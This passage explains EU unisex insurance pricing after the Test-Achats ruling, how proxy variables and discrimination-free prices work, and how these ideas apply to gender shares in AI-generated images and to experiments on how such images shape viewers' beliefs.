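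Belgium used the exemption only for life insurance. Its law allowed insurers to price by sex even before the national regulator had published the required data, as long as they had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. In 2008 the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged this law in Belgium's constitutional court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 5(2) was valid.

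### Kokott's argument about causes

Before ruling, the judges received an opinion from Juliane Kokott, one of the advocates general, who advise the Court but do not decide cases. Kokott (2010), in *Conclusões da Advogada-Geral Juliane Kokott*, began by noting that the Commission's original proposal for the directive had contained no exemption and had called sex-based premiums incompatible with equal treatment. In court, the Commission now defended the exemption as an expression of equal treatment, arguing that different situations call for different treatment. Kokott found that the Commission could not plausibly explain the change.

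She also doubted the new argument on its merits. If men and women were in different situations, the exemption should have applied everywhere. Instead, the same two customers could count as "different" in one member state and "comparable" in another, depending on whether national law had already adopted unisex prices.

Kokott's main objection was that insurers use sex as a stand-in for other causes. How long people live depends heavily on social and economic conditions and on habits, including work, diet, smoking, drinking and exercise. These no longer divide neatly between men and women. Insurers use sex because it is easy to record, but in her view that can't justify the substitution. She would have allowed differences that rest on clear biological facts.

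Stevens had made a smaller version of this point in *Manhart*, noting that men's heavier smoking may explain much of the gap in longevity. Burger replied that sex captures all the causes at once, whether or not anyone has identified them. He was correct about prediction, so Kokott's argument needs a legal premise as well as a causal one. Age and address also stand in for other causes, and insurers use both. Sex differs because European law gives people a fundamental right to equal treatment regardless of it.

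Her argument would also be hard to apply if an insurer recorded everyone's work, diet, smoking and exercise, and women still lived two years longer than men who matched them on all four. Sex would then no longer be a proxy for those factors, and someone would have to decide whether the remaining difference was biological or caused by something nobody had measured.

### The Court's narrower reasoning

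The Court gave its judgment on 1 March 2011. It agreed with Kokott that the exemption was invalid but did not adopt her account of causes. Its argument has four steps:

1. Equal treatment requires that "comparable situations must not be treated differently", unless there is an objective justification.
2. Whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law that distinguishes between them.
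3. The directive's purpose in insurance was to apply unisex premiums and benefits, so the legislature had already treated men and women as comparable.
4. Article 5(2) let states keep an exemption "without temporal limitation". It therefore worked against the directive's own aim and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women.

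The exemption became invalid on 21 December 2012. On the Court's reasoning, an exemption that expired after a few years might have survived. The Court did not rule that statistics about men and women were false or useless to insurers, or that every price based on them would violate the Charter.

The third step is the easiest to attack. The same legislature wrote both the rule and the exemption, and the preamble states that some risks may vary between the sexes. A critic can reasonably ask why the Court inferred the directive's purpose from the rule rather than the exemption. The wording gives the Court some support, because the preamble presents unisex premiums as the way to guarantee equal treatment and describes the exemptions as departures from that rule.

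The Court was right that states could keep their exemptions "without temporal limitation". Although states had to review them five years after December 2007, in the same month that the Court's ruling ended them, nothing obliged a state to abandon its exemption after the review.

More troubling, the outcome seems to depend on drafting. A separate directive on employment lets workplace pension schemes set different benefits for men and women when actuarial factors justify them. The European Commission concluded that the 2011 judgment did not affect this provision, reasoning that the employment directive defines such differences as not discriminatory, whereas Article 5(2) had made an exception to a ban. It applied the same reasoning to its proposal to let insurers keep using age and disability. If that reading is correct, a legislature could allow the same price difference by defining it as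 not discriminatory instead of making an exception for it. This is much less satisfying than Kokott's position, which at least explains what is wrong with the price.

It also left Europe with the opposite of the American rules. American employers may not offer pensions that differ by sex, but federal discrimination law does not stop insurers from selling them privately. Under the Commission's reading of the two directives, European insurers must sell unisex annuities to private customers, while workplace schemes may still pay benefits that differ by sex. The difference comes from whether each legislature chose to regulate employers' dealings with workers or sellers' dealings with customers, not from women's life expectancy.

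The delay is also open to criticism. If the exemption violated a fundamental right, it is awkward to let insurers keep relying on it for almost 22 months, and to let older contracts keep their sex-based terms after that. The practical reason resembles the one in *Manhart*, where the US Supreme Court did not want to upset funds that had planned under the old rules. Schanze's criticism that a single price wrongs careful women is about the result, and would apply equally if the European Court of Justice had reasoned better.

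### Knowing the difference and charging for it

The European Commission published its guidelines in December 2011 to explain what insurers could still do. Article 5(1) forbids differences in individuals' premiums or benefits because of their sex, but it doesn't forbid insurers from collecting information about sex or using it for other purposes.

| Practice | Permitted under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
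| Charging a man and a woman different prices for the same new policy because of their sex | No |
| Using sex to estimate reserves, the money set aside for future claims | Yes |
| Using sex to price reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves | Yes, if individual customers' prices don't differ by sex as a result |
| Aiming advertisements at women or men | Yes |
| Charging a woman more because breast cancer runs in her family, but not a man with the same family history | Yes |
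| Charging more for a car with a larger engine, although men drive more of them | Yes |
| Charging drivers by their height or weight | No |

An insurer needs some of this information to set a unisex price. The car insurer in the earlier example breaks even at 400 euros with 300 men, who cost 500 each, and 300 women, who cost 300 each. If the next year's customers are 400 men and 200 women, expected claims rise from 240,000 to 260,000 euros, and the break-even premium rises to about 433. An insurer that ignored its customers' sex would keep charging 400 and lose 20,000 euros.

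The guidelines' permission to target advertising by sex is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, because sex can still affect who hears about a policy. A common premium makes women the more profitable customers, so the insurer has a reason to advertise to them, although it generally may not refuse to sell a man the same policy.

The medical examples show that the rule lets insurers take account of physical differences between men and women. The normal range for haemoglobin, a protein in the blood, differs between the sexes, so the same test result can be healthy for a woman but a sign of anaemia in a man. An insurer may use a customer's sex to interpret that result, whereas in sex-based annuity pricing the insurer uses sex in place of facts about the customer.

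The last two rows of the table concern proxies. The guidelines allow insurers to use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. For car insurance, engine size qualifies, but a driver's height or weight does not. The guidelines give no numerical threshold, so insurers have to argue less obvious cases on their facts.

*Manhart* similarly let an employer count the women on its staff to estimate the total cost of its pension plan, but did not let it make each woman contribute more because women live longer on average. Both legal systems leave the statistic available and restrict what someone may do to a particular person because of it. Neither ruling prohibits a model from stating how much longer women live, but an insurer that used the same model to quote a European customer a higher premium because she is a woman would break the unisex rule, however accurate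 the model was.

Pictures are even further from what the European rule covers, because Directive 2004/113 does not apply to the content of media and advertising, according to the guidelines. Article 5(1) would not affect whether an insurer's advertisement showed 100 male drivers or 50 men and 50 women. *Test-Achats* is therefore not an authority either for or against requiring an equal mix in generated pictures.

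## What unisex pricing changed, and how other variables stand in for sex

In the almost 22 months between the *Test-Achats* ruling and the date it took effect, insurers' trade associations publicised forecasts. Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling* (2012) summarises one prepared in 2011 by the economics consultancy Oxera from data on several European countries. Oxera expected young women's motor premiums to rise by at least 11% on average and men's income from annuities to fall by 5% or more. It also expected women to pay at least 30% more for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set number of years.

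These figures are minimums, so even a very large change would be consistent with them. An earlier UK forecast is easier to test. Oxera's *Gender in insurance pricing* (2010), which draws on a report for British insurers, modelled 2008 data from major companies. It forecast that motor premiums would rise by almost 25% on average for women under 25 and fall by 10% for men of the same age.

Averaging the two prices can by itself make the rise that much larger than the fall. Suppose two thirds of an insurer's customers are men, who pay £1,000, and the rest are women, who pay £700. A common premium of £900 brings in the same money. Men pay 10% less than before and women pay 29% more, because women start from a lower price and the common premium is closer to the men's price, as most customers are men.

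### What British drivers paid

Price comparison websites had quotes from before and after the change. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling* compares quotes for more than 20,000 drivers from before 13 December 2012 with quotes from 21 December onwards. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reports figures from a rival site, MoneySupermarket. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports the results of a price index from the AA, a British motoring organisation. GoCompare made the longest comparison, using 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Gil-Bazo's *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (2016) cites that comparison to dispute a British minister's claim that the European court had made women's insurance more expensive.

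| Figures from | Age of women | Change in their motor premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Uswitch | 17–18 | +50% (£1,307 to £1,965) |
| Uswitch | 19–21 | +13% (£971 to £1,098) |
| MoneySupermarket | 17–19 | +22% (£231) |
| AA | 17–22 | about +12% |
| GoCompare | 17–20 | +£9 |

Young women's premiums rose in every row, and by more than 11% in the first four. GoCompare's £9 rise is less than 1% of what young women were paying. But motor insurance became cheaper for almost everyone in 2013. The average premium in GoCompare's data fell by £146, while the average for women fell by £59. Women's premiums therefore fell by less than men's, although most women paid less than before.

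Uswitch describes the average rise of 8% for women of all ages as smaller than the predicted 25%. That comparison is unfair because the forecast was for women under 25.

The price table in Uswitch's press release shows that men's average premium fell from £658 to £619 and women's rose from £488 to £529. The gap therefore narrowed from £170 to £90, or from 26% of the men's average to 15%. In the same press release, Uswitch says the gap narrowed from 14% to 2%, which the table doesn't support. Uswitch doesn't explain these percentages, but they equal the sum and the difference of the 8% rise for women and the 6% fall for men, so they may be a mistake.

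Insurers could have followed the new rule and still produced a gap of £90. They had to charge a man and a woman the same if they were otherwise the same, but the men and women who asked for quotes probably differed in their cars, jobs and mileage. The age groups in Uswitch's table fit this explanation. The gap fell from £991 to £226 at ages 17 and 18, but only from £126 to £119 at ages 36 to 40, which suggests that little of the difference in the older group had come from sex itself.

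Oxera's *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013) avoids this problem by comparing the three cheapest quotes for the same typical driver and car in early and late December 2012. Quotes for young women rose after the change in Germany, Italy and the UK, the three countries shown. This is the cleanest evidence on how the rule affected prices, but it covers only one kind of customer, and Oxera was checking its own forecasts.

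For term life insurance, the new common price was generally much closer to the old price for men, who buy more of it. In the UK it was slightly above the old price for men, so the price rose for both sexes. Oxera suggests that other costs, such as changes in long-term interest rates, may explain this. The results support the forecast that women would pay more, but Oxera gives no average rise to compare with the predicted 30%. Insurers still offered every product to both sexes, and there was no clear evidence in the quotes that the ban had raised average prices.

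### Why the gap could widen again

Four years later, the Guardian column *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) presented the ruling as a failure. Its summary states that men had seen "a four-fold rise in premiums" since the ruling. This makes more sense as a rise in the gap between men's and women's premiums, which the headline also implies. A four-fold rise in the premiums themselves is hardly plausible, since it would have taken the £619 in Uswitch's table to almost £2,500.

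The gap between men's and women's average premiums can widen for reasons unrelated to the ban. If men pay £600 and women £500, and all premiums then rise by half, the gap grows from £100 to £150, although men still pay 20% more. Drivers may also have changed their behaviour. In 2010 Oxera expected cheaper insurance to lead some young men to choose more powerful cars, and more expensive insurance to make some young women put off buying a car. Both changes would raise men's average premium relative to women's, even if insurers charged otherwise identical men and women the same price.

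Other rules changed too. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2016) point out in *More for less?* that a reform of British injury claims in April 2013 aimed to cut legal costs and fraud. If men and women tend to make different kinds of claim, such a reform could alter the gap between them.

Many insurers also began to offer telematics devices, which measure risk by recording how a customer brakes, corners and accelerates. If young men drive less carefully on average, they will still pay more on average, but a careful young man will pay less than a reckless young woman. The ban allows this gap, and pricing by driving behaviour addresses the complaint that sex-based prices penalise careful men.

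HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) reviewed the rule and concluded that the final prices paid by men and women couldn't show whether the rule had worked. The review relied mostly on interviews with insurers, trade associations and comparison websites, and judged it "highly unlikely" that insurers still used sex to set prices. The industry had an obvious interest in giving that answer. The quotes from December 2012 are better evidence of the rule's immediate effect, because fewer other things could change in a few weeks. The later gap also reflects other changes in the market, including anything insurers did to replace the information they had lost.

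### Annuities and the choice of contract

In the annuity market, insurers can recover some of that information without asking customers anything. Before the ban, Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) studied this possibility in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, using a mathematical model of the British annuity market. At the time, people with certain pension savings had to spend much of them on an annuity but could choose among different kinds.

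In the model, some people are likely to live longer than others, and the insurer can't tell which, but sex is a clue. If the law forbids using it, the insurer can redesign the contracts so that customers sort themselves by life expectancy. For example, an annuity that pays more in the early years and less later appeals to people who expect to die sooner. More men than women would choose it, although the insurer offers it to everyone on the same terms.

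If everyone had to take the same kind of annuity, as in the US Social Security system, unisex pricing would move money from men to women. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that insurers could undo up to half of that transfer by redesigning their contracts. Men would still lose the equivalent of at least 3% of their retirement wealth in most of the cases they consider. These results come from a model, not measurements of what happened after 2012. The model also assumes that nobody can leave the market, so we can learn little from it about voluntary annuities, which men might stop buying.

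Oxera's forecast for men's annuity income was similar in size. In the British quotes it collected for its 2010 article, £100,000 bought a 65-year-old man £6,510 a year and a woman £6,111, or 6% less. A common rate halfway between the two would reduce the man's income by about 3%. He could lose more than 6% only if women's rates also fell, so the European forecast of a fall of 5% or more was high for the UK. The 2010 article's forecast of 2% or more was more plausible there. Oxera's 2013 article reports that the new rates were mostly between the old rates for men and women, but it gives no average loss.

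### How a car can stand in for its driver's sex

A motor insurer that stops asking about sex may still charge for it through a proxy, a variable that carries information about group membership and can stand in for it. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) illustrates this with car colour. In its example, colour has no effect on accidents, women cost £1,000 to insure and men £1,500, and men drive 80% of the red cars and 20% of the blue ones. Red cars then cost an average of £1,400 to insure and blue ones £1,100, so colour looks like a risk factor to an insurer that prices by it, but only because it is correlated with sex.

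A regulator can ban pricing by car colour without losing anything useful. Engine power is harder to regulate because it affects risk and also correlates with sex. Suppose a powerful car costs 600 euros a year to insure when a man drives it and 400 when a woman does, while a small car costs 400 for a man and 200 for a woman. The two types are equally common, and men drive 80% of the powerful cars and 20% of the small ones.

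For either sex, a powerful car costs 200 euros more than a small one. But if the insurer simply omits sex and charges each type of car its average cost, it will charge

- 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560 euros for a powerful car, and
- 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 200 = 240 euros for a small one.

The difference is now 320 euros. Engine power accounts for 200 of them, and the other 120 arise because most drivers of powerful cars are men. A woman with a powerful car therefore pays 560 euros, although women with such cars cost the insurer 400 on average.

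Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, looked for this effect in one motor insurer's data. They compared two ways of making the insurer's pricing formula unisex. The industry's usual method leaves sex out and lets the weights on the other variables adjust. The alternative removes the direct effect of sex but stops the other variables from standing in for it. They concluded that proxy effects were likely to influence the usual method's prices for younger and older drivers. The study shows that the problem can arise in real data, but it covers only one insurer, so it doesn't show how large the problem is across Europe.

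It is less clear whether insurers deliberately looked for proxies. The AA suggested that they were giving more weight to other factors, including occupation. The credit rating agency Fitch replied, in the commentary Actuarial Post published, that occupation is a valid guide to driving habits and had not served as a proxy for sex. Fitch pointed to a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, who are mostly men, received lower quotes than nurses, who are mostly women. But that was before the ban, when insurers could still use sex directly and had no need for a substitute. Occupation can also be both a valid risk factor and a proxy, as engine power is in the example.

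### The discrimination-free price

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) propose a way to keep engine power as a risk factor without using it as a proxy for sex. The insurer first estimates the cost of insuring men and the cost of insuring women with each type of car. It then averages the two costs, using the same mix of men and women for every type of car.

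In symbols, let *Y* be the cost, *X* the car and *D* the driver's sex. Omitting sex gives the price

Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = *d*] × P(*D* = *d* | *X*),

where the sum runs over both sexes and the weights are the shares of men and women among people with that car. The discrimination-free price is

Σ E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = *d*] × P(*D* = *d*),

where the weights are the shares among all customers. In the example, half of all drivers are men, so a powerful car costs 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 500 euros and a small car costs 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300. The difference is exactly the 200 euros that engine power adds.

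The average man's price is the average of the two prices, weighted by the share of men who drive each type of car. When the insurer omits sex, this is 0.8 × 560 + 0.2 × 240 = 496 euros. The table gives the results for four tariffs, in euros.

| Tariff | Powerful car | Small car | Average man | Average woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By car and sex | 600 (men), 400 (women) | 400 (men), 200 (women) | 560 | 240 | 320 |
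| By car, omitting sex | 560 | 240 | 496 | 304 | 192 |
| Discrimination-free | 500 | 300 | 460 | 340 | 120 |
| Common premium | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Omitting sex removes only 128 euros of the 320-euro gap between the average price for men and the average price for women. The discrimination-free price removes 200 euros, and the remaining 120 arise because more men choose powerful cars. Someone who thinks men and women should pay the same on average will object to the remaining gap, but Lindholm and colleagues don't claim to remove it. Their formula deals only with the use of proxies, which they distinguish from a worse average outcome for one group.

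The same method applies to other characteristics, such as ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues later tested it on a motor insurer's data, according to City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023). Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

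### What the formula needs and what it costs

An insurer can't calculate the discrimination-free price without data on the characteristic it wants to neutralise. To neutralise sex, for example, it must estimate how much men and women with the same car cost to insure, so it needs records of some customers' sex. Collecting this data is manageable, and the European rule allows it. But many insurers have no records of ethnicity, and customers may not want to disclose theirs.

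The price can also bring in too little money. Lindholm and colleagues show this with an invented health insurer that has 589 customers' worth of cover and 112 claims. Women account for 44.8% of the cover overall but 85% of the cover for smokers, and they claim more often than men. Omitting sex gives rates of 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers. The formula changes these to 20.0 and 18.4, which together pay for only 110.8 claims, so the insurer runs slightly short. Raising the weight given to women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the gap.

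That correction is possible because the formula works with any fixed mix of men and women. Someone therefore has to choose a reference distribution even when the aim is to remove sex from prices. It could be the mix among the insurer's customers, all drivers in the country or the adult population. In the car example, a mix of 60% men would raise both prices by 20 euros, to 520 and 320, and leave the difference between them at 200.

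Competition causes a more serious difficulty. At the discrimination-free prices, the insurer loses 60 euros on each powerful car, which costs 560 on average, and gains 60 on each small one. A rival could charge drivers of small cars 240 euros and leave the first insurer with the powerful ones, a form of adverse selection. In a 2011 article, Oxera calculated the same kind of price for its own engine-size example and called it "not sustainable". That is a fair warning to an insurer acting alone, but a weaker objection to a rule that binds every insurer, or to a scheme that transfers money from insurers with many small cars to those with many powerful ones.

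Sometimes the data don't include the costs that the formula needs. If education is a rating factor and one of its categories is "girls' college degree", the insurer can't observe what a man in that category would cost, because no man will ever belong to it. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the variable or assuming that sex has the same effect in every category, though nobody can check that assumption for a category with no men.

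### Deleting group words from a model's input

Deleting "he", "she" and other words for sex from a model's input is like omitting sex from an insurance tariff, because names, jobs, places, schools and hobbies still give clues to it. Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a model reads an engineer's job application and 16% of engineers are women. If the applicant plays a sport ten times as common among women as among men, the odds that the applicant is a woman rise from 16:84 to 160:84, a probability of about 66%. A second, independent clue five times as common among women raises the probability to about 90%.

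Language models strongly associate one such clue, a person's job, with sex. In the audit *Generating the Modal Worker*, two of the four models usually gave every worker with the same job title the same sex, even though the prompts contained no group word to delete.

Such associations can also be wrong, as they were for chefs in all four models. In the car example, the price of a powerful car at least reflects a real difference in cost between men and women, whereas a language model that treats a job as a sign of someone's sex may rely on a pattern that doesn't exist in the world. However, the audit doesn't show that models use these associations when they judge real applicants.

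Removing the ethnicity field eliminated the small difference in the Manhattan Institute's experiments, which is some evidence that deletion can work. Either the rest of the file revealed little about ethnicity or the models didn't act on what it revealed. Real applications usually contain more clues to ethnicity than a short test case, so a developer would have to repeat the test on real files before relying on deletion.

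A developer could adapt the discrimination-free price to models that score people. Rather than hide an applicant's sex, the developer would score the application once as a man's and once as a woman's, then average the two scores with fixed weights. If the man's version scores 80 and the woman's 70, equal weights give 75 whatever the applicant's sex. The developer would have to change the name and every other clue to match the stated sex. As with the insurance formula, this is a problem when a clue has no counterpart, such as a degree from a women's college.

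Proxies create a different problem for generic pictures. Being an engineer is correlated with sex, and a model has to reflect that correlation to match the real share of women among engineers. A developer who wants a proportional target should check that the model has learned the correlation accurately, not try to erase it. For a uniform target, the developer has to counteract the correlation, because leaving sex out of the prompt doesn't produce an even split, as Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers show.

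## Choosing a prescribed distribution

When someone asks only for "an engineer", the developer can aim for real shares, equal shares, above-parity shares, or a blend of real and equal shares.

The main argument for matching real shares is that people who treat the pictures as a survey of the occupation will get roughly the right answer. But a proportional target needs a trustworthy base rate for a suitable reference class, and under it about half of the users who get four pictures of engineers will see only men. Critics add that pictures reflecting an occupation's imbalance may help preserve it.

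An even split can be prescribed without a base rate. Richter and colleagues point out that researchers tend to use one for subjects that labour statistics don't cover. An even split is hard to fault for "a person walking a dog", but it greatly overstates women's share of engineers.

Equal shares also depend on how the groups are defined. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) call equal representation perhaps the most intuitive target, and they tuned a version of Stable Diffusion XL to produce it for six racial groups. The face dataset they used has seven, but they merged East Asian with Southeast Asian. Under equal shares, merging them reduces their combined share of the people pictured from 2 in 7 (29%) to 1 in 6 (17%).

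Above-parity shares are meant to compensate for past under-representation. If advertisements, films and textbooks have shown too few female engineers for decades, showing more women than men now might offset that. Richter and colleagues quote earlier research that suggests over-representing a group "temporarily", for example in advertisements, to draw attention to discrimination. The compensatory argument doesn't establish how large the share should be or when the over-representation should end. If developers applied it evenly, most pictured nurses would also be men, and a developer who wants it only for male-dominated jobs has to explain why. Over-representation suits a single advertising campaign better than a default setting for millions of users.

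### Blending real and equal shares

A blend takes a weighted average of the real share *p* and the equal share *u*:

*q* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wu*

A weight of *w* puts the target a fraction *w* of the way from the real share *p* to the equal share *u*. For the earlier hypothetical occupation with 30% women, *p* = 30% and *u* = 50%, so *w* = 0.5 gives a target of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40%. The table gives the target share of women for this occupation and for two real ones from US labour statistics.

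| Occupation | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical occupation | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Engineers | 16% | 24.5% | 33% | 41.5% | 50% |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2% | 71.9% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 50% |

The same formula covers the other targets. A weight of 0 gives real shares and a weight of 1 gives equal shares. In the hypothetical occupation, a weight of 2 gives 70% women, which is above parity, and a weight of −0.5 gives 20%, which exaggerates the real difference.

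*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) is an early discussion of these options. It describes a "stereotype model" that exaggerates differences, a "reality model" that matches labour statistics and a "balanced model" that makes shares equal "or closer to equal", but recommends none. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson says he would feel better if designers at least knew the consequences and chose deliberately.

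A blend is easy to calculate, but the developer needs a reason for choosing a particular *w*, and calling 0.5 a fair compromise isn't a reason. If half of a model's users want real shares and the other half want equal shares, a batch with 40% women gives neither half what it wants. The developer would do better to let each user choose.

One possible justification uses two penalties, (1 − *w*)(*q* − *p*)² for missing the real share and *w*(*q* − *u*)² for missing the equal share. Their sum is lowest at *q* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wu*, so *w* represents how much equality matters to the developer compared with accuracy. In the hypothetical occupation with *w* = 0.5, the total penalty is 100 for a target of 40% and 200 for a target of either 30% or 50%.

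This result depends on squaring the misses. If the penalty is instead proportional to the miss, all three targets have a penalty of 10, and with any other weight between 0 and 1, either the real share or the equal share has the lowest penalty. A blend therefore makes sense to someone who thinks one large miss is worse than two small ones. That view is plausible, but few people who propose a compromise will have considered whether they hold it.

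A developer could instead start from what each user sees. Suppose users get four independent pictures of engineers, and the developer wants no more than 20% of users to see only men. Then (1 − *q*)⁴ must be at most 0.2, which requires *q* to be at least 33%, or a weight of about 0.5. The 20% limit is still a value judgement, but others can understand and dispute it. The developer could also put one woman in every set of four. No users would then see only men, rather than up to 20%, and the overall share of women would be 25%, which is closer to the real share than 33%.

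### Testing whether pictures change beliefs

People who fear that lopsided pictures entrench inequality, or hope that balanced ones reduce it, assume that pictures affect viewers. Most experiments on this question used image search results.

Kay and colleagues asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people search results with a manipulated share of women and immediately asked again. The first estimates were quite good, with real shares accounting for about 72% of the variation in them.

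The researchers then predicted each person's second estimate from their first estimate (weight 0.803) and the share of women in the pictures (weight 0.070). They summarise the 0.070 weight as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread as 7 percentage points. Estimates would move that far only if the pictures went from no women to all women. Increasing the share of women in the pictures from 16% to 50% would raise the average estimate by 0.07 × 34, or about 2.4 points. Allowing for sampling error, the increase could be roughly 1 to 4 points.

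Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found much larger effects by using unfamiliar occupations. They showed 130 Americans mock search results for chandlers, drapers, perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). For each occupation, the pictures showed either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Beforehand, most participants thought a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, participants picked a woman as the more likely worker 31% of the time if the pictures had shown 90% men, and 58% of the time if they had shown an even split.

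Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job, based on photographs. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing an even split than after seeing 90% men. In a later experiment with 128 people, they chose the woman about 33 points more often after seeing 70% women than after seeing 90% men. This is some of the only direct evidence on above-parity depictions, and it is mixed. The pictures with 70% women overcame the initial preference for men, but participants then strongly favoured women. Participants hired women more than half the time even after seeing an even split.

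These results suggest that pictures matter most when viewers have little else to rely on. Nearly everyone has met or read about nurses and engineers, but participants may know nothing about perukers beyond a page of search results. The hiring task also gave participants little other information. Real employers usually have a work history to read, so the 25 points are a poor guide to how much pictures change actual hiring.

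Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared pictures with text in *Online images amplify gender bias*. Their 423 American participants each rated 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Before rating the occupations, one group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, another did the same with descriptions from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. The picture group's ratings were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than either other group's.

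This difference is small, and the researchers measured how strongly people associated an occupation with one sex, not how accurate they were. A participant who went from seeing nursing as slightly female to heavily female would count as more biased, even though most nurses are women. The researchers also gave a timed sorting test meant to detect automatic associations between men and science. The picture group scored higher than the control group, and still did three days later, but the difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive.

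Pictures might also affect how viewers see their own prospects. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) showed people search results with different shares of women and people of colour. Both shares affected viewers' impressions of an occupation and how much they felt they would belong in it, and the effects depended on the viewer's own race and gender. A student who knows exactly how many engineers are women can still find a page of male engineers discouraging, so a small effect on estimates doesn't rule out an effect on ambitions.

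### Experiments with generated pictures

In one of four experiments with generated faces, AlDahoul and colleagues showed participants six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or three men and three women. Participants then estimated what percentage of such workers in the United States are men. The all-male set raised estimates relative to those of people who saw no pictures, and the mixed set lowered them.

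The results for race were less consistent. Seeing pictures of six white chefs, dietitians or journalists had no significant effect on people's estimates of how many workers in that occupation are white, whereas seeing one face from each of six racial groups lowered the estimates. AlDahoul and colleagues describe every such drop as a reduction in bias, but that is correct only if the people who saw no pictures had guessed too high.

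A newer experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) used pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the managers pictured, although men of all races make up only 44.3% of US financial managers. Participants repeatedly looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and did the task again.

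The proportion of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it fell from 28% to 27%. The pictures were less accurate than what viewers likely believed beforehand, so this is better evidence of harm than a rise in an estimate alone would be. The researchers replicated the finding in a second experiment but don't know how long the effect lasts.

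Given these experiments, search results are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect. Whether a picture is attributed to an AI or a person seems to matter little. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI had generated the faces and others that an artist had made them, and found no significant difference.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to generated pictures, which are often more lopsided than search results. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues' figures work out to about 54% men in US labour data and 57.5% in Google Images. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports 93% men in generated pictures of stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their occupations differently, but the 90% male pages that Vlasceanu and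 Amodio tested resemble what many image models now produce for male-dominated jobs.

The output a user sees also varies with the model and the prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of hospital staff with six models. Adding "corporate" to the prompt tended to produce more men, and adding "beautiful" more women, although such words barely changed the output of one model, Qwen-Image. Someone making pictures for business slides may therefore see a different mix of men and women in a profession than someone making posters. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, when small effects might add up or fade.

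### What users say they want

Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, about chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. (The paper says "kindergartner", but participants evidently took this to mean teachers, since they thought most were women.) Participants first estimated how many in ten people in each category were men or women. The researchers mixed these questions with nine irrelevant ones, such as how many people suffer from depression, to hide the purpose of the study.

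Each participant then looked at 11 pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and chose the most appropriate mix. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each type of answer. It leaves out people who thought the category was evenly split or were wrong about which sex was the majority, so the rows don't add up to 100.

| Category | Believed share of men | Chose the share they believed | Chose equal shares | Chose above parity | Chose between belief and parity | Chose a bigger majority |
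|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 |
| Firefighter | 82 | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| Nurse | 24 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Terrorist | 85 | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Thief | 73 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 |

Overall, only 26% of answers matched the participant's own estimate exactly, 5% were equal shares and 12% were above-parity shares. In another 14%, participants asked for ten people of the majority sex, even though they knew the minority existed. Those participants probably wanted typical examples rather than a cross-section. Similarly, when Kay and colleagues asked people to choose a picture for a business presentation, both men and women tended to pick a worker of the sex that was more common in the job.

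Richter and colleagues conclude that users prefer pictures that reflect reality as they see it. The averages support this, since the mean preferred and believed shares did not differ significantly for firefighters, kindergarten teachers or thieves. Women's answers followed the same pattern as men's, and people with low scores on a sexism questionnaire answered much like those with high scores.

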